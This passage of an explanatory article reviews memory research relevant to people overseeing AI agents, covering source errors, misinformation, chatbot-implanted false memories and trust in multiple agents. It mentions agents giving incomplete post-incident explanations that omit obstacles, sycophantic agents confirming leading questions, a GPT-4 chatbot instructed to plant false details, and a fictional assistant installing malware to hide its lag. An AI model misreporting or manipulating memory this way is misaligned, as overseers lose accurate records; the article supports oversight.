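The experiment used one chatbot and short pieces of writing, so programmers overseeing agents might do better or worse. An overseer who correctly remembers that an idea was not theirs still has to work out which of six agents proposed it, which the participants never had to do.

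The participants also made every final decision themselves, whereas agents can make decisions while the overseer is busy elsewhere. The researchers expect people to remember even less of the process in that case but did not test it.

They suggest doing both steps alone or both with AI, because people remembered sources better that way. Overseers will often be unable to do this, because they review an agent's plan to correct it, and correcting it combines their ideas with the agent's.

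### Remembering a check that an agent made

People who watch someone else perform an action sometimes remember performing it themselves, which psychologists call observation inflation. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* (Lange, Hollins and Bach, 2017) describes the experiments that first reported it. People read instructions such as "Lift the pen" and carried out some of them. They then either watched videos of an actor carrying out some of the same instructions or read those instructions again. Two weeks later, those who had watched the videos were more likely to claim they had carried out instructions they had only read.

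One explanation is that watching a movement activates some of the brain systems used to make it, which leaves a memory similar to that of acting. Lange and colleagues tested this by having 35 people take turns with a partner forming letters and shapes with their bodies. Each person made 45 poses and watched 45. The next day, they had to repeat either their own poses or their partner's.

Those trying to repeat their own poses made an average of 23.8 correct ones and 8.3 of their partner's. Those trying to repeat their partner's poses made an average of 15.9 correct ones and 7.7 of their own. Some of these errors will be coincidences, since a person who invents a pose may happen to match one from the day before.

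If the explanation based on movement were right, people should rarely attribute their own actions to a partner, but they did so about as often as they made the opposite error. In a second experiment, people performed another movement task while they watched. This should have interfered with any imitation in the brain and so reduced the errors, but it did not. Lange and colleagues found no support for the movement explanation and discuss source monitoring as an alternative.

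Their result is relevant to AI agents because an overseer watching text appear in a terminal sees no bodily movement to imitate. We would have little reason to expect observation inflation in that setting if it depended on imitation, but if it is an ordinary source error, it could affect any activity that a person follows closely.

An overseer might then remember making a check that an agent made. This is an inference, since these experiments involved physical actions by people. Suppose the overseer watches the migration agent count the rows in the old and new databases, and the totals match. A week later, the overseer remembers seeing the totals and being satisfied with them. They would remember much the same if they had run the count themselves, so they may tell a colleague that they checked the row counts.

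There are also reasons to expect overseers to make fewer errors than participants in the experiments did. Making a check involves deciding what to compare, typing the command and interpreting the result, so an overseer who didn't make the check may notice that they don't remember doing any of this. They are probably most likely to misremember routine checks that they have made many times, because they can easily imagine having made them again.

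Mistaking an agent's check for one's own matters most when a company requires a person to verify something before release. The company then believes that a person has verified the work when only an agent has. If overseers forget a check of their own, they usually waste only the time it takes to repeat it.

Researchers could test this directly by having overseers make some checks themselves, watch an agent make others, and read only the results of the rest. A week later, the overseers would say who had made each check. If they claimed to have made more of the checks they had watched than of those they had only read about, that would be evidence of observation inflation with AI agents.

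### Recording who proposed and who verified

The safest time to record these facts is at the moment of editing or approval, while the overseer still knows them. A note on the connection limit could read:

- Proposed by: migration agent, at 300
- Changed by: overseer, to 200
- Verified by: test-suite agent, which ran the load test
- Overseer's part in the check: read the summary, did not run the test

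The last line guards against the overseer later remembering an agent's check as their own. Someone reading the note later couldn't tell from "verified" alone whether the overseer ran the test, watched an agent run it, or read that it had passed.

*The AI Memory Gap* similarly recommends annotating drafts, saving copies, and recording where both the ideas and the text came from. A version history usually shows only whose account saved each line. If the overseer rewords an agent's idea and types it in, the history will attribute it to the overseer, which is also the memory error participants made most often in that experiment. A display that marks AI-written passages would miss the borrowed idea too, unless it also tracked proposals.

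Writing such a note for every small approval would take too long. A note is most useful when the overseer has changed the substance of a plan, or when other people will rely on a check. Software can fill in the agent's name and the time, so the overseer only has to add what they changed and what they checked themselves.

If nobody kept a note, the overseer can try to recall their own contributions and the agents' together. Hollins and colleagues gave another group of students a sheet with one column for their own answers and one for their partner's. After a week, 19.4% of the answers in the partner's column were the student's own, compared with 30.6% when different students had listed only their partner's answers. In *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016), same-sex pairs made more source errors than mixed-sex pairs, but this difference disappeared when people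 recalled both partners' ideas at once.

An overseer preparing a disclosure of AI use could make the same two columns, one for their own ideas and one for the agents'. If they remember rewriting a plan, they should leave it out of both columns until they have looked up who proposed it.

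## Reconstructing an incident from memory

By the time a colleague asks which agent changed the connection limit, the overseer of the online shop has probably read the agents' explanations, skimmed an AI-written summary and talked to whoever covered the lunch hour. Any of these can alter what the overseer remembers, through the misinformation effect. The effect often involves a source error, in which people believe they saw something they only read or heard about.

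### How a question can change a memory

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. All the students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign or, in the other version, the yield sign. For 100 students, this question named the wrong sign. After a 20-minute reading task, everyone saw the stop-sign and yield-sign slides and chose the one they had seen before.

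Students chose correctly 75% of the time if the question had named the right sign, but only 41% of the time if it had named the wrong one. This gap overstates the effect of the wrong hint, because the first group had been reminded of the right answer. A second experiment, with 90 students, included a group whose question mentioned no sign. In that group 63% chose correctly, compared with 70% after a correct hint and 43% after a wrong one, so the wrong hint lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

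Loftus and colleagues tested whether the misled students had remembered the real sign and just gone along with the questionnaire. They explained the purpose of the study, then asked each student which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two answered both questions correctly. An overseer who repeats a wrong detail from an agent's explanation may likewise believe it.

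A third experiment, with 648 students, varied the timing. The misleading question did more harm when students read it just before the test than straight after the slides. Students who had received no hint were guessing by the second day. An incident inquiry has the same timing problem, because the overseer reads the explanations just before answering questions about something that happened a week earlier.

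*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews five decades of this research. One explanation they give for the effect of delay is that people with a weak memory of an event are less likely to notice that new information contradicts it. They also describe an experiment in which misinformation misled people more after three exposures than after one, and more still when it came in different forms. An overseer could read a wrong claim in an agent's message, read it again in a summary and then hear it in a meeting.

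FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful repetition of the original result from 2025.

### Whether the original memory survives

In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) objected that such results don't show damage to the original memory. In their experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man stealing from an office, then read a description of the theft. For example, the misled group might see a hammer in the slides and then read about a screwdriver. Some people then chose between the hammer and the screwdriver, as in the usual test, while others chose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned.

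| Choice in the test | Correct, not misled | Correct, misled |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer or screwdriver | 72% | 37% |
| Hammer or wrench | 75% | 72% |

If reading about a screwdriver had erased the memory of the hammer, the misled group should have done badly on both tests. McCloskey and Zaragoza proposed that many people had never remembered the hammer. Without the misleading text, these people would have guessed, and half would have been right. After reading it, they had a reason to choose the screwdriver.

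This accounts for most of the drop, but not all. If people who forgot the hammer guessed between the two tools, a score of 72% means that about 44% remembered it. The misled group scored only 37%, so even if everyone who had forgotten the hammer chose the screwdriver, some people who remembered the hammer must have chosen it too. McCloskey and Zaragoza explain this by proposing that these people remembered both tools and trusted the text over their own memory.

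In a later experiment, misled people were as accurate as others when the suggested item was not among the answers. But they responded more slowly, so the misinformation had interfered with their memory in some way.

The objection implies that an overseer who has read a wrong explanation may still have a usable memory of the event, so it is worth questioning them carefully. But if the overseer never noticed which agent changed the limit, they have no memory of it to recover, and pressing them for a name will only produce a guess or the name they have just read. The questioner should make it easy to answer "I don't know."

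Lindsay and Johnson (1989), in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source*, found that people's errors about what they had seen depended on how they were questioned. People looked at a picture of an office and then read a description of it. For some of them, the description included objects that were not in the picture. When these people were asked only whether they had seen each object in the picture, they often claimed to have seen the added ones. When people were asked instead whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither, the misinformation effect disappeared.

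If a colleague asks "Did the migration agent change the limit?", the overseer can answer yes just because the idea feels familiar. It is better to ask how the overseer knows and to list the possible answers: they saw the agent do it, read about it in a report at the time, read about it after the outage, heard about it from someone, or are inferring it from the agent's task.

Asking about sources does not remove every error. In *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021) showed a one-minute video of a car robbery to 56 Russian speakers who also knew English. The participants then read two witness reports, one in each language, each containing five false details. When they misjudged the source of a false detail, they named the Russian report more often than they said neither report contained it. An overseer who has read several agents' explanations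 could similarly attribute a claim to the wrong agent.

Warnings also help, even after someone has read the misinformation. A meta-analysis cited in a review by Loftus and colleagues found that such warnings reduced the effect by nearly half on average, though results ranged from no benefit to complete protection. Warnings about particular details worked much better than general ones. Telling an overseer that the summary gives the wrong time for the restart should therefore help more than reminding them that summaries contain mistakes.

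### When witnesses compare notes

Misinformation can also come from another witness. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed pairs of people a film of the same event. Partners believed they had watched the same film, but each version was shot from a different angle and included details missing from the other. Some pairs discussed the event before each person recalled it alone. Of those who talked, 71% reported something they had learned only from their partner. Younger and older adults were equally susceptible.

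Two overseers on the same shift are in a similar position because they usually have different windows open. If one saw the migration agent ask for more connections and the other saw the limit change, talking may help them work out what happened, but their accounts then no longer confirm each other. If both now name the migration agent, one may just be repeating what the other said, much as two agents may report the same test run.

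Machines can also influence what people remember. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a recognition test and influenced their memory about as much as humans did.

### When a chatbot supplies the false detail

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that interviews witnesses can change what they remember. They showed 200 online participants a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group went straight to the memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One question implied that the robbers had arrived by car, when they had walked.

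One group answered the questions in an online form, and another answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group used a chatbot running GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details and to tell people who rejected those details that their answers did not match the evidence. All four groups took the same memory test a few minutes later and again after a week.

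| Group | False details accepted, same day | False details accepted, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the five false details, so 36.4% means that the average person accepted 1.8 of them, not that 36.4% of people formed a false memory. On the first day, the GPT-4 group accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group. After a week, it accepted less than twice as many, because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. The first memory test mentioned the false details, so the test itself may have planted some of them.

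The difference between the two chatbots suggests that the comments caused much of the harm. In one exchange, a participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

Confidence is harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence in false memories was 1.02 in the GPT-4 group and 0.48 in the control group. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The gap therefore partly reflects how many people accepted a false detail and does not show that people in the GPT-4 group were twice as sure of their false memories. Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between the groups.

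A later study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), compared conversations with written summaries. After reading an article, its 180 participants either read an honest or misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or, in the control group, did neither. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), the model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and each condition had 36 people, who took the memory test soon afterwards. People who talked to the misleading chatbot also remembered the fewest true points and were the least confident overall.

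The evidence about summaries is less clear. According to the study's abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in a group, the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

Both studies used chatbots that the researchers had told to mislead people, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. An overseer can still prompt misleading answers by accident. If they ask, "You raised the limit because of the holiday sale, didn't you?", an agent inclined to agree may confirm it and add reasons. Chan and colleagues identify this tendency, called sycophancy, as a risk to memory. Open questions such as "Why did you change the limit?" give the agent less to agree with.

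Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired their memory of the incident and affected how they perceived it. Because they only read about the incident, the participants are more like an overseer who follows agents through text reports than like the witnesses in the robbery experiment.

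### What the overseer reads after a failure

The usual materials of an inquiry, such as the agents' explanations, AI-written timelines and messages from colleagues, are post-event information. An agent writes its explanation after the failure, so the explanation should not count as a record made at the time, though it may be accurate and may draw on records the overseer never saw.

Explanations and summaries can also leave things out. Suppose the migration agent could not open the file of expected customer traffic, so it estimated how many connections the shop would need. After the outage, it explains that it set the limit according to expected traffic. This is defensible, but it omits that the agent could not open the file, which may be the most useful fact in the inquiry.

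An omission in a record can also affect the overseer's account. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, had 97 students watch a theft in virtual reality while a simulated camera recorded the scene from chest height. A week later, half of them wrote a statement. All the students then watched either their own recording or an unrelated video, after which they revised their statement or wrote their first one. The recording made the statements more complete and accurate, but students who revised a statement after watching their recording also removed true details that the camera had missed.

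An overseer who remembers an error message about a traffic file might likewise leave it out of their account because the agent's explanation does not mention it. This is an inference, since the students watched video, which people may trust more than an agent's text.

Summaries can also make a result sound broader than it was. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* describes a study that checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts for this. Ten models wrote the summaries, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. An incident summary could similarly turn "the load test passed with 200 connections" into "the load tests passed".

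Police forces already face a version of this problem when AI drafts their incident reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that some systems work from an officer's notes or answers and others from body-camera recordings, and that the officer then edits and signs the draft. Techdirt's *ChatGPT Is Pitching In To Help Federal Officers Misrepresent Confrontations With Protesters* describes a federal officer who gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to write the narrative. Judge Sara Ellis, who found discrepancies between official accounts and camera footage, wrote that this practice "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

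### John Dean and the White House tapes

The best-known comparison of a witness's memory with a recording comes from the Watergate scandal. In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, gave a Senate committee detailed accounts of his conversations with Nixon. Few people then knew that Nixon had taped them. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the transcripts.

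Neisser found that Dean had got almost none of the conversation right for the meeting of 15 September 1972, nine months before the testimony. Nixon had not made the opening remarks that Dean attributed to him. Dean was still right about the larger point, that Nixon knew about the cover-up. He was more accurate about the meeting of 21 March 1973, especially the part in which he delivered a report he had prepared.

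Dean also assigned a real conversation to the wrong meeting. He testified that on 13 March he and Nixon had discussed paying a million dollars to the Watergate defendants, but the tapes show that they discussed it on 21 March. Neisser argued that people who have had many similar conversations can remember what those conversations had in common while being wrong about any one of them.

An overseer who has approved 20 database requests may have the same difficulty. They may correctly remember that the migration agent kept asking for more connections, which would help explain the failure, but misremember which request they approved on the day in question, or whether they approved it at all. The tape settled the date of Dean's conversation, which no amount of questioning could have done reliably.

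Dean had also prepared by working through newspaper cuttings and placing his own actions in the sequence they described. This may have helped him put events in order, but it mixed other people's accounts with his memory before anyone had recorded what he could recall unaided. An overseer who reconstructs the day from an AI-written timeline mixes the AI's account with their own memory in much the same way.

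### An order of work for the inquiry

Getting the shop running again comes first, and the team may need the logs for that. Anyone not needed for the repair can start on their account of the incident at once.

The overseer should write down what they remember before reading any explanation. A good model is the self-administered interview, a booklet that witnesses complete on their own, following instructions to picture the scene again, report everything they can without guessing, and draw a sketch. An overseer could note which windows were open, what they were working on, which requests they remember approving, and what they are unsure about.

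*Protecting Eyewitness Evidence* (Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, 2009) found that people who used the booklet reported more correct details than people who simply wrote down what they remembered, and did about as well as people questioned by a trained interviewer. In a second study, people who completed the booklet soon after watching a simulated crime recalled more correct details a week later than people who had not completed it. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) found that brief early questioning by a chatbot also improved people's memory in a later interview.

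Using a general chatbot as a writing assistant is riskier than using that one, which asked a standard set of questions. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people write a witness statement with either an ordinary GPT assistant or one that followed an eyewitness interview protocol. Some people with the ordinary assistant asked it for details they might have missed, although it had not seen the event. Among people with the protocol assistant, the sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall better. The study was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either assistant was better than writing without AI.

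There is also evidence against recalling first. *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, 2009) found that people who took a memory test before hearing misinformation were more likely to repeat the misinformation later. Writing an account may therefore fail to protect the overseer's memory, and could even make it more vulnerable. The stronger reason to write one is that the account itself doesn't change. The overseer should date it, leave it unedited and put any later corrections in a separate note, to avoid losing true details like those that the students in Adams and colleagues' study removed.

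In the booklet studies, people wrote their accounts soon after the event, but the shop's overseer did not know that the connection limit mattered until a week later. The overseer's account will therefore have more gaps, though it will still show what they believed before reading the explanations.

An early account can also embarrass the person who wrote it. Anderson (2025) describes police officers who want to watch their body-camera footage before writing a report, because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility. Overseers may have the same fear. The person leading the inquiry can reduce it by saying in advance that differences between a first account and the log are normal and will not count as evidence of dishonesty.

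The next step is to separate the witnesses until each has written an account, mainly because of Gabbert, Memon and Allan's result. The witnesses can talk freely once their accounts are on file. It also makes sense to question the six agents separately, because an agent that answers late in a shared channel can build on the earlier answers.

The questioner should then ask for the source of each claim, as Lindsay and Johnson's finding suggests. The result might look like this:

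| Claim | How the overseer knows |
|---|---|
| The migration agent asked for more connections | Saw the request, but forgets the wording |
| I approved the request | Inference: I approve most of its requests |
| The limit went up to 200 | Read it in the agent's explanation after the outage |
| The checkout agent was idle at the time | A colleague mentioned it |

Only the first row records something the overseer observed. Without the second column, an incident report could present all four claims as eyewitness evidence. The table also shows what to look up first, in this case the approval.

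The overseer should open the raw log only after this, and before reading any summaries. They can search for the name of the setting and the hour of the change instead of reading the whole log. If the log records which instance acted and who approved the action, they can settle most of the table's entries in minutes. The first accounts still matter for what the log may lack, such as a spoken approval or what the overseer thought a request meant.

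The reason for opening the log before the summaries is that a recording does not always correct a false report. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, used real body-camera footage of a police officer hitting a man with a baton. In the accompanying report, the officer claimed that the man had struck him and was carrying a knife. The footage showed neither, and all 43 people in a separate group who checked it for a knife said there was none. People who read the report and watched the footage still reached conclusions that fitted the false report.

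Spearing and colleagues found more encouraging results when they tested two safeguards against errors in the AI-generated report: watching the body-camera footage and actively looking for mistakes while reading. They concluded that both were largely effective, but their conference abstract about the same research, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes the protection as partial. No experiment has compared the two orders of reading with overseers and agent logs, so putting the log first is a precaution that takes little effort.

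The overseer should read the agents' explanations and the AI-written summaries last. These can point to causes that nobody thought to search for, but the overseer should read them as Spearing and colleagues' participants did when looking for errors. That means checking each claim against the log and marking any that the log does not support. The overseer should also search the log for failed commands and missing files near the time of the change, because an agent's explanation may leave out an obstacle it met.

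## Judging each agent's reliability

When an overseer keeps agents' track records in memory, attributing one agent's error to another distorts both agents' records. How much this matters depends on how often the overseer makes such mistakes.

Suppose ten agents do 100 tasks each. One makes 20 errors and the other nine make two each, or 38 in all. The overseer notices every error but assigns a share m of them to the wrong agent, picking at random among the other nine. The bad agent keeps 20(1 − m) of its own errors and receives 2m from the others, so it appears to have made

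20(1 − m) + 2m = 20 − 18m

Each good agent keeps 2(1 − m) of its errors. It also receives 20m/9 from the bad agent and 16m/9 from the other eight good ones, which gives

2(1 − m) + 36m/9 = 2 + 2m

| Errors assigned to the wrong agent | Bad agent appears to have | Each good agent appears to have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 |
| 30% | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The last row is pure guessing, since a random choice among ten agents is wrong 90% of the time.

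At 30% misattribution, the bad agent still stands out. At 80%, the average gap is only two errors, which chance can easily hide. The bad agent alone would have the highest total in only about three out of ten such records. If a company withdraws permissions from any agent with an error rate above 10%, the bad agent would lose them at 30% and probably keep them at 80%. Even 80% is realistic for people who paid little attention to the source. In the website experiment by Metzger and colleagues, people named the wrong site for about four in five of the statements they thought they had seen before.

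An overseer who knew m from a self-test could try to estimate an agent's true error count from the remembered count. With m at 80%, the true count is 9 times the remembered count minus 30.4, so a remembered count of 5.6 gives an estimate of 20. But one extra remembered error raises the estimate by nine. The correction also assumes that misattributed errors fall on the other agents at random, and they usually don't.

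### Blaming the agent one already suspects

When people guess which agent made an error and get it wrong, they tend to blame particular agents. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes work by Bayen and colleagues showing that expectations influence these guesses, not the ability to remember the source. Some expectations come from general knowledge, and people learn others during a task. If one source supplied most items of a certain kind, people guess that source for such items about as often as it supplied them, which psychologists call probability matching.

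An agent with a reputation for carelessness will therefore get blamed for errors whose source the overseer has forgotten. Suppose ten agents make four errors each, but the overseer believes the checkout agent is careless. The overseer remembers who made 20 of the 40 errors, including two of the checkout agent's, and guesses for the rest. If they guess the checkout agent ten times, they attribute 12 errors to it and an average of 3.1 to each of the others. The checkout agent then seems about four times as error-prone as the others, although all ten are equally reliable.

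The overseer may take those 12 errors as confirmation. How long the false reputation lasts depends on how many sources they remember and how they guess the rest. If they guess in proportion to last month's record, they will name the checkout agent for 30% of the forgotten errors in the next month, and its total will fall to eight, then to six the month after. The excess halves each month because the overseer remembers half the sources. An overseer who remembers only a tenth of them would remove a tenth of the excess each month. An overseer who remembers half but always names the likeliest suspect for the rest would never correct the mistake, and would count 22 errors against the checkout agent every month.

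Suspicion can distort an overseer's record of each agent's errors, even if the overseer remembers correctly which agent made each one. An overseer who distrusts an agent will probably check its work more often and so find more of its errors.

### Remembering surprising behaviour

Overseers might be partly protected if bad behaviour were especially memorable. *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* summarises its researchers' work on memory for cheats. Their early studies found that people remembered negative behaviour better than positive behaviour, but their later results were mixed. They suggest that people remember cheating because it violates their expectations, not because the human mind evolved a special ability to detect cheats.

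On that account, people who expect to be cheated should find honest behaviour memorable. *Trustworthy Tricksters* found that violating a negative expectation affected source memory in people who strongly feared exploitation. The study corrected for guessing, because someone who calls everybody a cheat will identify every cheat correctly even without remembering any of them.

*Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* describes experiments in which people see the names of household items in expected or unexpected places, such as shower gel or a frying pan in a bathroom. Here too, people remember the source better when it was unexpected, after correction for guessing.

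Expectations therefore affect memory and guessing in opposite directions. An overseer will probably remember a blunder by the agent they trust most. They are less likely to remember a routine slip by an agent they consider careless, but they will tend to blame that agent when they forget who made a mistake.

People also misjudge which sources they will remember. According to *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, they predict better memory for expected sources but actually remember unexpected ones better. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* extended this research to partners who cheated or cooperated in a game. An overseer with the same illusion might rely on memory for routine errors, even though those most need a written note.

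*Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, a study of social cooperation, cites earlier work that found no advantage for surprising behaviour in older adults. The study also tested whether extra mental load would remove the advantage in its own participants and found no effect.

A larger difficulty is that participants in these experiments see a face and say whether that person cheated, whereas the overseer starts with an error and has to say which agent made it. The agents also have no faces, and most of their errors are honest mistakes, which may provoke less of a reaction than cheating does.

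### One faulty agent and trust in the rest

An overseer who knows which agent failed may still lose trust in the others. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each part of a system separately.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The results suggest that people combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability.

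A later experiment used agents more like those an overseer would supervise. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), people supervised four drones that identified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate, people rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three were always right. Participants also spent more time verifying images and made more mistakes themselves. This happened even though the researchers provided performance information, so showing overseers how agents perform may not be enough to stop distrust of one from spreading to the others.

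Not all studies find system-wide trust, in which one component's failure lowers trust in the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews early experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. When one subsystem failed from time to time, people's trust in the other two did not fall. Those experiments ran over several days. Most of the studies that did find system-wide trust were short, and many put people under time pressure or gave them a second task. Overseers who work with the same agents for weeks may therefore learn to judge each one separately, but they also work under the kind of pressure that seems to encourage system-wide trust.

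Making agents look different does not necessarily help people judge each one separately. Lopez and colleagues describe a study by Kluck and colleagues in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Trust still spread from one drone to the others, just as it did when the drones looked alike.

Lopez and colleagues tested voices instead. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

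| Assistants | Trust in the faulty room, before and after | Average trust in the other rooms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47, then 21 | 46, then 65 |
| Four voices | 45, then 24 | 45, then 42 |

With four voices, students' trust fell significantly only for the faulty room, and Lopez and colleagues take this as evidence that distinct voices encourage people to judge each part separately. But with one voice, trust in the perfectly reliable rooms rose, and students ended up rating them 44 points above the faulty one, compared with 18 points with four voices. The larger gap would be more useful to an overseer deciding which agents to rely on.

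Lopez and colleagues consider whether the one-voice group had learned how reliable the other rooms were. They think this less likely, because the ratings changed when a different room got worse. Either way, the number of voices did not significantly affect how much students used the automation. The experiment therefore only weakly supports giving every agent its own voice to improve judgments of reliability.

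Distrust can also spread beyond a single system. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about a workplace assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to excuse falling behind. In the first experiment (720 participants), this lowered moral judgments of chatbot assistants in general when the assistant was a chatbot, and of human assistants in general when it was a person. The second experiment (684 participants) gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs and all humans. The bad behaviour still affected judgments of AIs, but not of humans. These were moral judgments of a fictional story, so they are weak evidence of how far an overseer would reduce an agent's permissions. But they suggest that naming an agent won't by itself stop people from generalising.

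Some generalising from one agent to others is reasonable. If six agents run on one model and the migration agent misreads a configuration file, the other five may have the same weakness. The error is much weaker evidence about them if the cause was an instruction that only the migration agent received. Before restricting all six, the overseer can give the same file to another instance and see whether it makes the same mistake.

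### Claims from a discredited agent

An overseer who correctly decides that an agent is unreliable may still believe things it said earlier. In a related pattern that psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people stop associating the message with their reason for doubting it.

The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland and colleagues found that an army propaganda film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They first suspected that viewers had forgotten the untrustworthy source. Later experiments showed that people could often still name the source, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that it came to mind less readily when people thought about the topic.

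*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. Among people who had a reason to doubt a message, agreement rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between the first and later tests. People who received no message changed by the same amount, so on average the rise was no larger than the ordinary drift in opinions. Among people who had a reason to accept the message, such as a credible source, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The advantage of a credible source therefore shrank, mainly because people came to agree less with its message.

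Agreement did rise, by about 0.25 standard deviations, when the reason for doubt came after the message and people had the ability and motivation to think about the message. The rise was larger when a disclaimer said something was wrong with the message (0.22) than when the message came from a source with low credibility (0.02). Timing may explain part of that difference, because the disclaimers always came after the message. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the reason for doubt, the rise was larger where fewer people did.

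These results give little reason to expect a report to become more convincing over time if the overseer already distrusted the stock agent when reading it. The risk is greater when the doubt comes afterwards. For example, an overseer might carefully read that a supplier's delivery times are stable, plan around this, and learn the next day that the stock agent never opened the delivery records. A few weeks later, they may remember the claim but not why they stopped believing it.

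Warning people in advance may not solve this either. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed people 15 news headlines, three of which the researchers made up. People saw a warning that a headline was false before the headline, beneath it, or after rating its accuracy. Two weeks later, more than 400 people rated headlines again without warnings.

The warning that came first worked well that day, but two weeks later it had no significant advantage over a correction given afterwards. By the end of the study, people judged an average of 1.36 of the three false headlines to be true, even though everyone had been told that all three were invented. The study did not measure whether people remembered the warnings, so it cannot show that they had forgotten them. People were also more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, but this bias is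 less of a concern for claims about delivery times.

An overseer who discovers that an agent has been unreliable should lower its score. They should also search the log for its earlier claims, mark the doubtful ones as withdrawn wherever they appear, and recheck any that a current decision depends on.

### Changing the wrong thing after a loss

Overseers can also misjudge an agent because they misunderstand what caused a failure. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end. The analysis covered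 26 players, who each played six games.

Both advisers gave imperfect advice. The defense adviser tended to send aircraft immediately and in groups, but players scored better when they sent defenders later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks affected the score less. Players who had attacked early were more likely to do so again if the game had gone well. After a bad game, they often switched to attacking later, even when they kept the same overall strategy. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often corrected the wrong part of their play and blamed the wrong adviser.

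That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. The main analysis of offense timing included only pairs of games in which a player's overall strategy stayed the same, so it could not show that players changed their offense instead of their defense. A further analysis that included games in which players changed their defensive timing found a similar shift towards later attacks. In the wider results, players whose defensive timing matched the defense adviser's often changed strategy after bad games, so some players changed their defense, which mattered more.

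The study also inferred blame from players' actions, but a player might have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming the offense adviser. Parakh and Feigh asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers. The best strategy was the one that scored highest in these games, and the researchers did not prove that it was optimal.

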